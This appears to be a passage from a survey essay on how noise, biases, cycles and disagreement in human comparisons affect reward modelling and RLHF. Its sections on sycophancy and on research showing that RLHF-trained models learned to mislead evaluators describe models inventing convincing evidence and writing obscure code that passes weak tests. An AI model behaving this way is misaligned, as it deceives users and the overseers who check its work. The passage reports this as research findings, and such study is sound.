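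In an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), inmates of Michigan prisons judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. They picked a third rectangle, slightly larger than both, 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, so any model with one score for each rectangle should predict the same accuracy.

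People choosing between gambles show a similar pattern. He and Natenzon describe a study in which Soltani and colleagues gave 21 Caltech students a safer and a riskier lottery, adjusted for each student to be about equally attractive. Students chose a third lottery, which was plainly better than the safer one, over the safer one 95% of the time. They chose it over the riskier one only 78% of the time, although the safer and riskier lotteries were meant to be worth the same to them.

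Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of the distance between options with several features. They weight the difference in each feature by its importance and add up the results, ignoring which option each difference favours. The ease of a comparison depends on the gap in value between the options divided by this total. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, and approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel.

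Their paper illustrates the idea with a customer who uses 12 gigabytes of data a month on a phone plan that costs $10.95 plus $4.45 per gigabyte. Switching to a plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte would save $11.95 a month. It costs 5 cents more in fixed fees and $12 less in data, so the ratio is 11.95/12.05, or 0.99. Switching to a plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte would save slightly more, $13.15, but the customer has to weigh $21.05 more in fixed fees against $34.20 less in data, so the ratio is 13.15/55.25, or 0.24. The usual preference model predicts slightly fewer mistakes with the second switch than with the first, while Shubatt and Yang's model predicts many more.

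They tested this by asking people to choose the cheaper phone plan for an imaginary customer with known data use. They collected an average of 37 choices on each of 662 problems, and paid some participants according to how much money one of their choices saved. Participants made mistakes about 5% of the time when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and about five times as often on the problems with the lowest ratios. Neither allowing for the size of the saving nor excluding people who said they had used a calculator changed this relationship.

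This is unusually direct evidence against the assumption that mistakes depend only on the gap in value, because each problem had an objectively correct answer. Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates, but there they had to estimate people's preferences to identify mistakes. On the payment problems, this "error" rate ranged from around 5% at the highest ratios to 50% at the lowest.

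An annotator who compares two unrelated essays faces trade-offs like those in the second pair of phone plans. One essay may be more accurate and the other better organised, so the annotator has to decide how much each quality matters. As with hidden flaws, standard training will underestimate differences between dissimilar answers relative to those between near-copies.

An annotator may also have no settled view of how to trade accuracy against organisation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that an ordinary reward function assumes complete preferences, meaning that a person always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. They suggest representing an option's value as a range or as several separate numbers. If a bonus fails to settle the choice between Paris and Rome, the person may find the comparison difficult or may have no preference between them, not even indifference.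 Collecting more answers can help only if the comparison is difficult, by averaging out the noise.

### Duplicates and the set of options

Economists call Luce's choice axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" because, under it, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This causes a problem with near-duplicate options, which economists often associate with Gérard Debreu. Suppose a person is equally likely to walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right. If two more paths open on the right, almost identical to the first, Luce's rule gives each of the four paths a 25% chance. The chance of going left falls from 50% to 25%, although the person has gained no meaningfully new option.

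Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, from 1972, avoids this. In this model, a person picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and rejects every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option is left. Features that all the remaining options share can't eliminate anything, so only the differences matter. For two options,

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

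where a is the total importance of the features that only A has, and b is the total for those that only B has.

If Paris and Rome each have unshared attractions worth 10 and the bonus is worth 0.1, people always choose Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, and choose it over Rome 50.2% of the time. Rome's share stays at 49.8% when plain Paris is added as a third option, because any attraction of Paris that eliminates Rome leaves both Paris trips, and the bonus then decides between them. For pairs, elimination by aspects is a special case of moderate utility, with the distance equal to a + b. Elimination by aspects doesn't allow for mistakes on easy pairs, since it predicts that people never choose an option whose features are all included in the other's.

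Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapt the same idea to robots, for which near-duplicates are everywhere. A robot arm can follow endless slight variations of the same path, and some kinds of movement have many more variations than others. Their model, LESS, gives each path a probability proportional to

exp R(A) / D(A)

where D(A) is the total similarity between A and all the available paths, including A itself. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, D is 3 for each of them and 1 for the left-hand path. The left-hand path then keeps its 50%, and each of the others gets a third of the remaining half.

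The researchers tested this online with 80 people and excluded three for failing an attention check. One group chose between a left-hand path and a right-hand path of equal length. A second group had the same choice plus two more right-hand paths, also equally long. In the first group, 47.5% went left. Given that figure, the usual model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the usual model's prediction but not from LESS's.

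The second group had only 37 people, so the margin of error was about 16 percentage points either way. People also favoured one of the right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted. Each person chose only once, so the experiment can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. If about half of people like going left, extra paths on the right won't change their minds, even if each person chooses without any noise.

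LESS matters most when a robot learns from demonstrations, because each demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. The usual model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then calculated the probabilities using a sample of alternative paths. In one task, LESS gave more consistent results than the usual model from a single demonstration, across different samples of up to 100 paths. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the usual model was more consistent.

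In ordinary comparisons of two clips, LESS reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, because the similarity between the clips adds the same amount to D for both and the correction cancels. LESS therefore solves the problem of the duplicate paths but not the problem of the small bonus on the Paris trip, where the probability within a pair has to depend on the distance between the two options.

### Decoys and ways of asking

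Adding a similar option can also have the opposite effect from the one LESS predicts. In the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B makes people more likely to choose A. LESS predicts that the decoy takes more from A than from B because it is more like A. Elimination by aspects also rules out the effect, since adding an option can never raise another option's chances in that model. In the related compromise effect, people favour an option more when a new alternative puts it in the middle of the range. Researchers have since disputed how reliably the attraction effect appears when options are not presented as tables of numbers.

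Shubatt and Yang show how a decoy could influence a sensible person who finds comparisons difficult. Suppose someone initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better option. The person then sees that A is better than the decoy, but can't compare the decoy with B. Three rankings are still possible: A, B, decoy; A, decoy, B; and B, A, decoy. A is ahead of B in two of them, which is a little evidence in favour of A, so a person with no other information will choose A.

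This is a prediction of their theory, but they did test a related one about how people express preferences. They gave 151 people pairs of lotteries, such as a 98% chance of $4.50 and a 19% chance of $23.50. In direct choices, people usually picked the safer lottery. But when they stated the sure amount of money each lottery was worth to them, they valued the risky ones more highly on average. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, and they valued the safer ones more highly.

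According to Shubatt and Yang, a lottery that almost certainly pays $4.50 is easy to compare with a sure payment, whereas a small chance of a large prize is hard to compare with one. When people are unsure, their valuations move towards the middle of the list of amounts, which raises the value they give the risky lottery. In reward learning, scores and comparisons from the same annotators can therefore rank two options in opposite orders. Annotators who see only two answers at a time are less exposed to decoys than those who rank several at once.

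### Whether people's preferences go in circles

Difficult comparisons can weaken a preference without reversing it. Cycles are more serious because no reward function can represent the preferences of a person who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference holds two-thirds of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

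Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce such cycles. In the version with modern prices, the first offers a 7/24 chance of winning $28.00. Each of the next four adds 1/24 to the chance and takes $1.40 off the prize, so the last offers an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the tiny difference in odds and take the bigger prize. The same person may take the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, because that difference in odds is too large to ignore. Tversky showed eight people each of the ten possible pairs 20 times and concluded from their choices that people could have intransitive preferences. He had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because a screening task suggested that they were prone to cycles.

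Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that his method can't distinguish a cycle from a change of mind. Their example is a professor whose student offers her a choice of two places to meet, and who always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, one on each of three days, which gives these rankings:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
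|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each on two days out of three. Her pooled choices form a cycle even though her ranking is consistent on each day. Three annotators who each held one of these rankings would produce the same cycle, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

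Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. Any ranking that puts C above A also puts B above A or C above B. This limits how often a mixture of rankings can produce a choice of C over A: no more often than it produces B over A and C over B combined. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices form no cycle, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages, because the person chooses C over A 30% of the time, which is more than 10% plus 10%. The professor's choices stay within this limit.

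In Tversky's own data, this test found that six of the eight people broke the limit, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices for each pair. Only one student violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets. Two significant violations in 54 tests is fewer than they would expect by chance at the 5% level.

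The test could have missed weak cycles. It detected 77% of simulated violations, but Regenwetter and colleagues drew these at random from all the patterns that no mixture of rankings can produce, and many such patterns are far beyond the limit. Myung and colleagues had reached a conclusion closer to Tversky's with a Bayesian analysis, although they did not consider mixtures of rankings. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reports that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on his evidence. *Risky decision making* (2016) also reports that recent attempts did not reproduce the pattern he reported.

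These results support the idea that people have rankings more than the idea that each option has one fixed score. The professor ranks the three places consistently on any given day, but a Bradley–Terry model can't describe her choices unless the day is one of its inputs. An annotator might similarly care most about accuracy in the morning and brevity by the end of a long shift. A reward model that averages over those states can miss a cycle in the data even though the annotator never holds a circular preference.

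### Learning without a single score

Developers can avoid the single-score assumption by training a network that takes two answers, A and B, together and outputs the probability that people prefer B. If U(A, B) is the logarithm of the odds in favour of B, the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which U(A, B) = R(B) − R(A). In general, U can be any function that changes sign when the two answers are swapped, so it can represent cycles as well as pairs that are unusually easy or hard to compare. But U doesn't by itself identify a best answer, so developers have to decide what objective to train the system on.

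Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets up a game between two language models, each trained to produce the answer people prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* defines the solution as a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The solution is then to give each answer a third of the time, because any single answer would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the others.

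In practice, the method also penalises both models for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic. They propose starting from one answer and drawing another, with a probability proportional to the reference model's probability of that answer times the odds that people prefer it to the current one. Repeating this step leads to a stable distribution of answers.

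The choice of method matters even for a simple cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. The table shows the share of each answer if the reference model produces all three equally often and any penalty has a weight of 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |
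| Bradley–Terry reward, with penalty | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Nash learning, with penalty | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |

A has the highest Bradley–Terry score because it beats B by a wide margin. A system that only maximises that score always produces A, even though people prefer C to A. Nash learning favours C, which never loses by much. The penalty makes the methods' results much more similar.

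Koriyama and Liang prove that Nash learning and their own method both reduce to ordinary RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If cycles and other departures from that model are small, the first step of either method is approximately ordinary RLHF, with each answer's reward equal to its average advantage over the reference model's answers. The second step adds the main correction for the departures, and later steps add little. These results about the algorithms don't establish that human preferences depart from a single score enough to justify the extra complexity.

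Counting cycles in a preference dataset would overstate how common cyclic preferences are, because noisy choices can also form cycles by chance. If three answers are equally good and an annotator judges each pair once, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. Even if neighbouring answers differ in quality by 1 and β is 1, the choices form a cycle about 13% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle of A over B over C over A is exactly as likely as the reverse. Luce proved that this balance holds only for choice probabilities that follow the model, so a consistent imbalance is evidence against it.

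Cycles can also arise because different annotators judge the three pairs. If annotators are equally divided among the professor's three rankings and a different annotator judges each pair, the choices form a cycle in the predicted direction 30% of the time and in the opposite direction 4% of the time. If the same annotator judges all three pairs without changing rankings, the choices never form a cycle. A dataset in which each annotator judges all three pairs several times, on different occasions, could separate circular preferences from careless answers and from disagreement between annotators. Cycles in an AI judge's choices reflect how that system compares answers and may not occur in people's choices.

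## Errors that lean in one direction

Random mistakes cancel out when enough people answer the same question, but a bias, which is a tendency to favour one kind of answer regardless of its value, remains. Collecting more answers then increases a learning algorithm's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 1 unit of reward, but A is longer, and annotators favor the extra length as much as they would 1.5 more units of reward. A is then ahead by 0.5, so at β = 1 about 62% of annotators choose it. If length had no effect, about 27% would.

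| Annotators who judge the pair | Majority picks the worse answer, random mistakes only | Majority picks the worse answer, with the length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 5 | 12% | 72% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 101 | Under 0.001% | 99% |

A standard fit to the biased choices scores A 0.5 higher than B. If each answer gets a bonus that depends only on its own features, its value and bonus add up to a single score, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Held-out loss and prediction accuracy then cannot reveal the bias.

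A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to handle, because the bonus depends on the position rather than the answer. If the true gap is 1 and the first position is also worth 1, people choose the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, they choose it 69% of the time on average, and a standard fit infers a gap of 0.8, which is too small but still ranks the answers correctly. Much of the work on order effects in judged text tests AI judges, so the size of the effect in people is less clear.

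### Confident wording and longer answers

Checking facts takes effort, so people may rely on an answer's tone instead. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by giving language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked several types of error in the answers, and were told to check factual claims with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves.

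| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the group of answers where the researchers found the most. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. That may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it would not explain why crowdworkers found more. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they rest on 300 answers spread over five sets of instructions, or about 60 per set. The researchers also concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

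Answers with more confident wording also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, which a separate group gave on a scale from 1 to 5 (correlation 0.68). Good answers may just sound more confident, but answers written under the instruction to sound authoritative also scored slightly higher than those written without a tone instruction, and those written under the instruction to sound uncertain scored lowest. This comparison doesn't fully isolate tone, because the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of requests the model refused from 3.5% to 24%.

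The evidence that people favour length for its own sake is weaker. In the same study, ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, but longer answers may have earned their ratings by containing more useful information. Hosking and colleagues also cite Kabir and colleagues, who found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Their data suggest that a wordy, chatty style helped, but 39% is well short of a majority.

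To measure a length bias directly, researchers would have to ask people to choose between two versions of an answer with the same information, one of them padded. If people chose the padded version 82% of the time, the extra length would be worth the 1.5 units in the example above.

### Agreement with the reader

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between AI answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score was a weighted sum of these features.

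The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% equals a bonus of 0.24 at β = 1, which on its own would reverse the majority's choice only when the true gap was smaller than 0.24. But several small bonuses can add up, and errors in GPT-4's labels probably made the estimated effects smaller.

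In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question using three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, with choices by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, with votes by the platform's users; and Community Alignment, with choices by annotators in five countries. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so they had an AI model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

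| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lean towards agreement, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Lean on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Lean on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

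The lean is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

These results weaken the idea that annotators generally like flattery. In HH-RLHF, annotators leaned towards agreement much more on valid factual claims, where agreement is right, than on invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its voters leaned furthest towards agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. The analysis doesn't hold other qualities of the answers constant, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better written.

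Experiments that assign people to different systems avoid part of this problem. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and said they were 13% more likely to use the system again for similar questions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a more limited effect. They told one version of a language model to put accuracy first, a second to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth to behave as usual. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

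Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. This version was right 82% of the time on a benchmark in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. But participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may therefore penalise disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, although each study had only about 50 people per version, too few to rule out a modest effect. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, endorsing users' stated views 72% of the time on another benchmark.

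### Answers that persuade people who try to be accurate

Annotators can also choose a false answer because it is convincing, whether or not it agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a reply that explained each mistake with one that argued for it. The researchers chose the false reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score from a preference model. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access, and they were not the users who held the misconceptions. They tended to choose the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

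Taking the majority vote of five workers improves accuracy when each worker is more likely than not to be right. If a false reply is so persuasive that each worker is more likely to be wrong, the majority is wrong more often than a single worker, as in the table at the start of this section.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of training that rewards answers people tend to approve. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

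Each group judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. In one version of the reading task, the reward came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and in the other it came from general preferences in Chatbot Arena.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
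| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. Carelessness alone can't explain the 58.5% figure, because people who guess at random between two answers are wrong only half the time. Evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read while passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

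When Wen and colleagues trained language models on correctness instead, people accepted the models' wrong outputs far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule to imitate how people check code, and did not learn it from human judgements.

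*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small lean in the reward into a large change in behaviour. RLHF usually multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λr), where r is its learned reward and λ measures the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a language model initially agrees with a false claim half the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher. After training, it will agree 62% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 4 and 99% at λ = 10.

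With more than two answers, the average reward doesn't always predict the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction depends on how the average of exp(λr) among the agreeing answers compares with the average among the correcting ones. As λ grows, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones. But if a language model almost never agrees with the false claim, training has little agreement to amplify.

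Results from a real system were mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This made two forms of sycophancy less common, but picking with a version of the model prompted to value truth reduced them further. Reinforcement learning increased two forms of sycophancy. The preference model was trained partly on AI judgements, so the increase can't be attributed to human bias alone.

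### When a taste is a mistake

An annotator who chooses a longer or more polite answer may value detail or courtesy, in which case the preference belongs in the reward function. But the same choice is a mistake if the annotator wanted an accurate answer and took length as a sign of accuracy.

We can't tell from choices alone which of these is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme case from Armstrong and Mindermann, in which a person who acts to satisfy their preferences is indistinguishable from one with the opposite preferences who always acts against them. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second description. In the longer-answer example, a value of −1 plus a bias of 1.5 predicts the same choices as a value of 0.5 and no bias.

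Expert answers can help separate mistakes from preferences when a question has a correct answer. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had to report factual errors, so missing one in a confident answer was a mistake, whatever tone they preferred. An expert has less authority over whether a reply is too curt. A doctor can identify false medical advice, but a patient may still reasonably want advice to be put kindly.

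Giving people more time can also distinguish a shortcut from a value, if the extra time raises β, so that people notice differences in value more reliably, but leaves the pull of the shortcut unchanged. If the longer answer is worse by 1 and length is a shortcut worth 1.5, doubling β changes the longer answer's advantage from 0.5 to −0.5, and the share of people who choose it falls from 62% to 38%. If people instead value the longer answer 0.5 more, doubling β raises its share from 62% to 73%.

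In the reading task by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so it is reasonable to call the hurried evaluators' wrong answers mistakes. But more time may not help people who lack the knowledge or sources to find an error.

Researchers could also show annotators what they missed and ask them to choose again. If someone learns that the friendlier answer contains a false claim and switches to the other answer, their first choice was probably a mistake by their own standards. If they keep their choice, they may value friendliness more than accuracy on that point. The explanation has to be neutral, because it could persuade people as easily as the original answer did.

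Agreement is the hardest case to classify. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants gave lower ratings to the version designed to be accurate. The participants were discussing policy questions on which reasonable people differ, so the lower ratings don't show that they preferred falsehoods. They may have disliked argument, which is a taste rather than an error.

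### Gains, losses and a reference point

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes another systematic departure from noisy rationality. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have or expect. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the last (diminishing sensitivity). They also misjudge high and low probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider prospect theory a better description of these patterns than standard rational choice.

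The usual formula for the value of a change x from the reference point is

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −L(−x)^a for losses

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were a = 0.88 for diminishing sensitivity and L = 2.25 for loss aversion. Ignoring how people distort probabilities, a person with these values would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $10 unless it could win them about $25.

In a comparison of two answers, the reference point could be the answer the annotator expected. Suppose answer B is one unit clearer than answer A but one unit less accurate, and the annotator cares equally about both qualities. If the annotator expected A, B represents a gain of 1 and a loss worth 2.25, so at β = 1 the annotator chooses B 22% of the time. If the annotator expected B, they choose it 78% of the time. The usual preference model predicts 50% in both cases because it gives each answer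 one score regardless of what the annotator expected.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses these ideas to train language models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that it requires only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, instead of comparisons. KTO treats the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and under a reference model as the answer's reward, r. The training objective is to maximise the average of

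w₊ σ(k[r − z]) for good answers, and w₋ σ(k[z − r]) for bad answers

where σ is the logistic function and k sets its steepness. The reference point z is an estimate of the average r over the model's own answers, so a good answer counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than that average. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, which gives diminishing sensitivity. The weights w₊ and w₋ can make bad answers count for more than good ones, but by default both are 1, which leaves out loss aversion.

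Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO performed as well as or better than training on comparisons for language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is evidence that the objective trains language models well, but it doesn't establish that annotators follow prospect theory. The reference point in the formula depends on the language model's probabilities, and nobody asks annotators what they expected. To test the theory, researchers could change people's expectations while keeping the answers the same, then check whether choices shifted as predicted.

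The shape of the curve may help for an unrelated reason, which is that labels that strongly contradict the language model have little effect on KTO training. Suppose an annotator labels an answer "good" when r is 5 below the reference point and k is 1. The slope of the KTO objective there is 0.007. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the slope for a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 5 is 0.993, about 150 times as large. A preference model with a constant error rate also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict it. This protects against random slips, but it doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share.

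### Preference models that allow for bias

A preference model can include a separate term for a suspected bias. For length, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B) + b(l(A) − l(B))]))

where l is an answer's length and b is the strength of the bias. After fitting both parts to people's choices, developers discard the length term and train the system only on R. If b(l(A) − l(B)) correctly comes out at 1.5 in the opening example, the remaining gap is −1, and the shorter, better answer ranks first again.

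R and b are hard to separate. A neural network that reads a whole answer can also detect its length, so it can attribute any share of the length effect to R without changing its predictions. Developers need either to restrict R or to gather more evidence about b, such as comparisons of padded and unpadded versions of an answer, or a sample of careful judgements. For example, if hurried annotators choose the longer answer 62% of the time and careful ones choose it 27% of the time, the log odds are 0.5 and −1, and the difference is the bias of 1.5.

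A single value of b may not be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the lean towards agreement on invalid moral claims ranged from −2 to +23 points between datasets, so a correction estimated on one dataset could be wrong for another. They suggest checking the data separately for each type of claim and reweighting it before training, so that agreement doesn't earn extra reward where the user needs correcting.

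Some developers skip the estimate and set a penalty directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, combines an existing reward model's score with a penalty that grows linearly with the length of the answer. This lowers the scores of long answers even when they scored well because of useful detail, so developers have to decide how much to value detail when they set the size of the penalty.

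*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) filters out features that are irrelevant to preferences. This should help when a reward model has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. But if annotators consistently favour long or flattering answers, length and flattery help predict their choices, so the filter would probably keep them.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making agreement with false beliefs more common, which keeps the resulting system as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In the two-answer example above, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward for agreement and keeps the rate at its original 50%. A language model that was sycophantic before RLHF therefore stays sycophantic. Developers also need a reliable way to detect when a user's claim is false, or the penalty will discourage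 agreement with true claims too.

Changing the instructions given to a preference model is an easier correction. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversations that Claude 2's preference model scored. Selecting answers this way reduced sycophancy more than using the original model did, but less than a perfect judge of truth would have. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that the original model selected from 4,096 candidates were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge. An AI model graded these answers for truthfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been happier with the corrected system.

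## Disagreement between people and the wording of the question

Annotators can disagree about two answers without any of them making a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B. A preference model with one score per answer fits a gap of log(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of A. It would fit the same gap if every annotator thought A slightly better and picked B by mistake 40% of the time. A system that always gives A would give 40% of its users the answer they like less in the first case, but would give everyone the answer they prefer in the second.

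*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers the possibility that people without a preference had to choose anyway. All three populations below produce the same 60–40 split.

| Annotators | Choose A | Two different people agree | One person answers the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone values A 0.41 more, with β = 1 | 60% | 52% | 52% |
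| 20% firmly prefer A, 80% have no preference and pick at random | 60% | 52% | 60% |

Asking the same people again helps tell these cases apart, provided they have forgotten their first answer, but adding more annotators doesn't. A "no preference" option would reveal the third case.

### Taste, ambiguity and carelessness

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or errors, and signal when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experiences. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to find out which kind is more common in two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5.

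One study counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

These figures don't show why annotators disagree. Even if the four annotators MultiPref assigns to each pair had identical values, they would disagree on 40% of forced choices at a gap of 2 and β = 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore read examples and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a pair. The table lists the causes found in at least 10% of pairs in one of the datasets.

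| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
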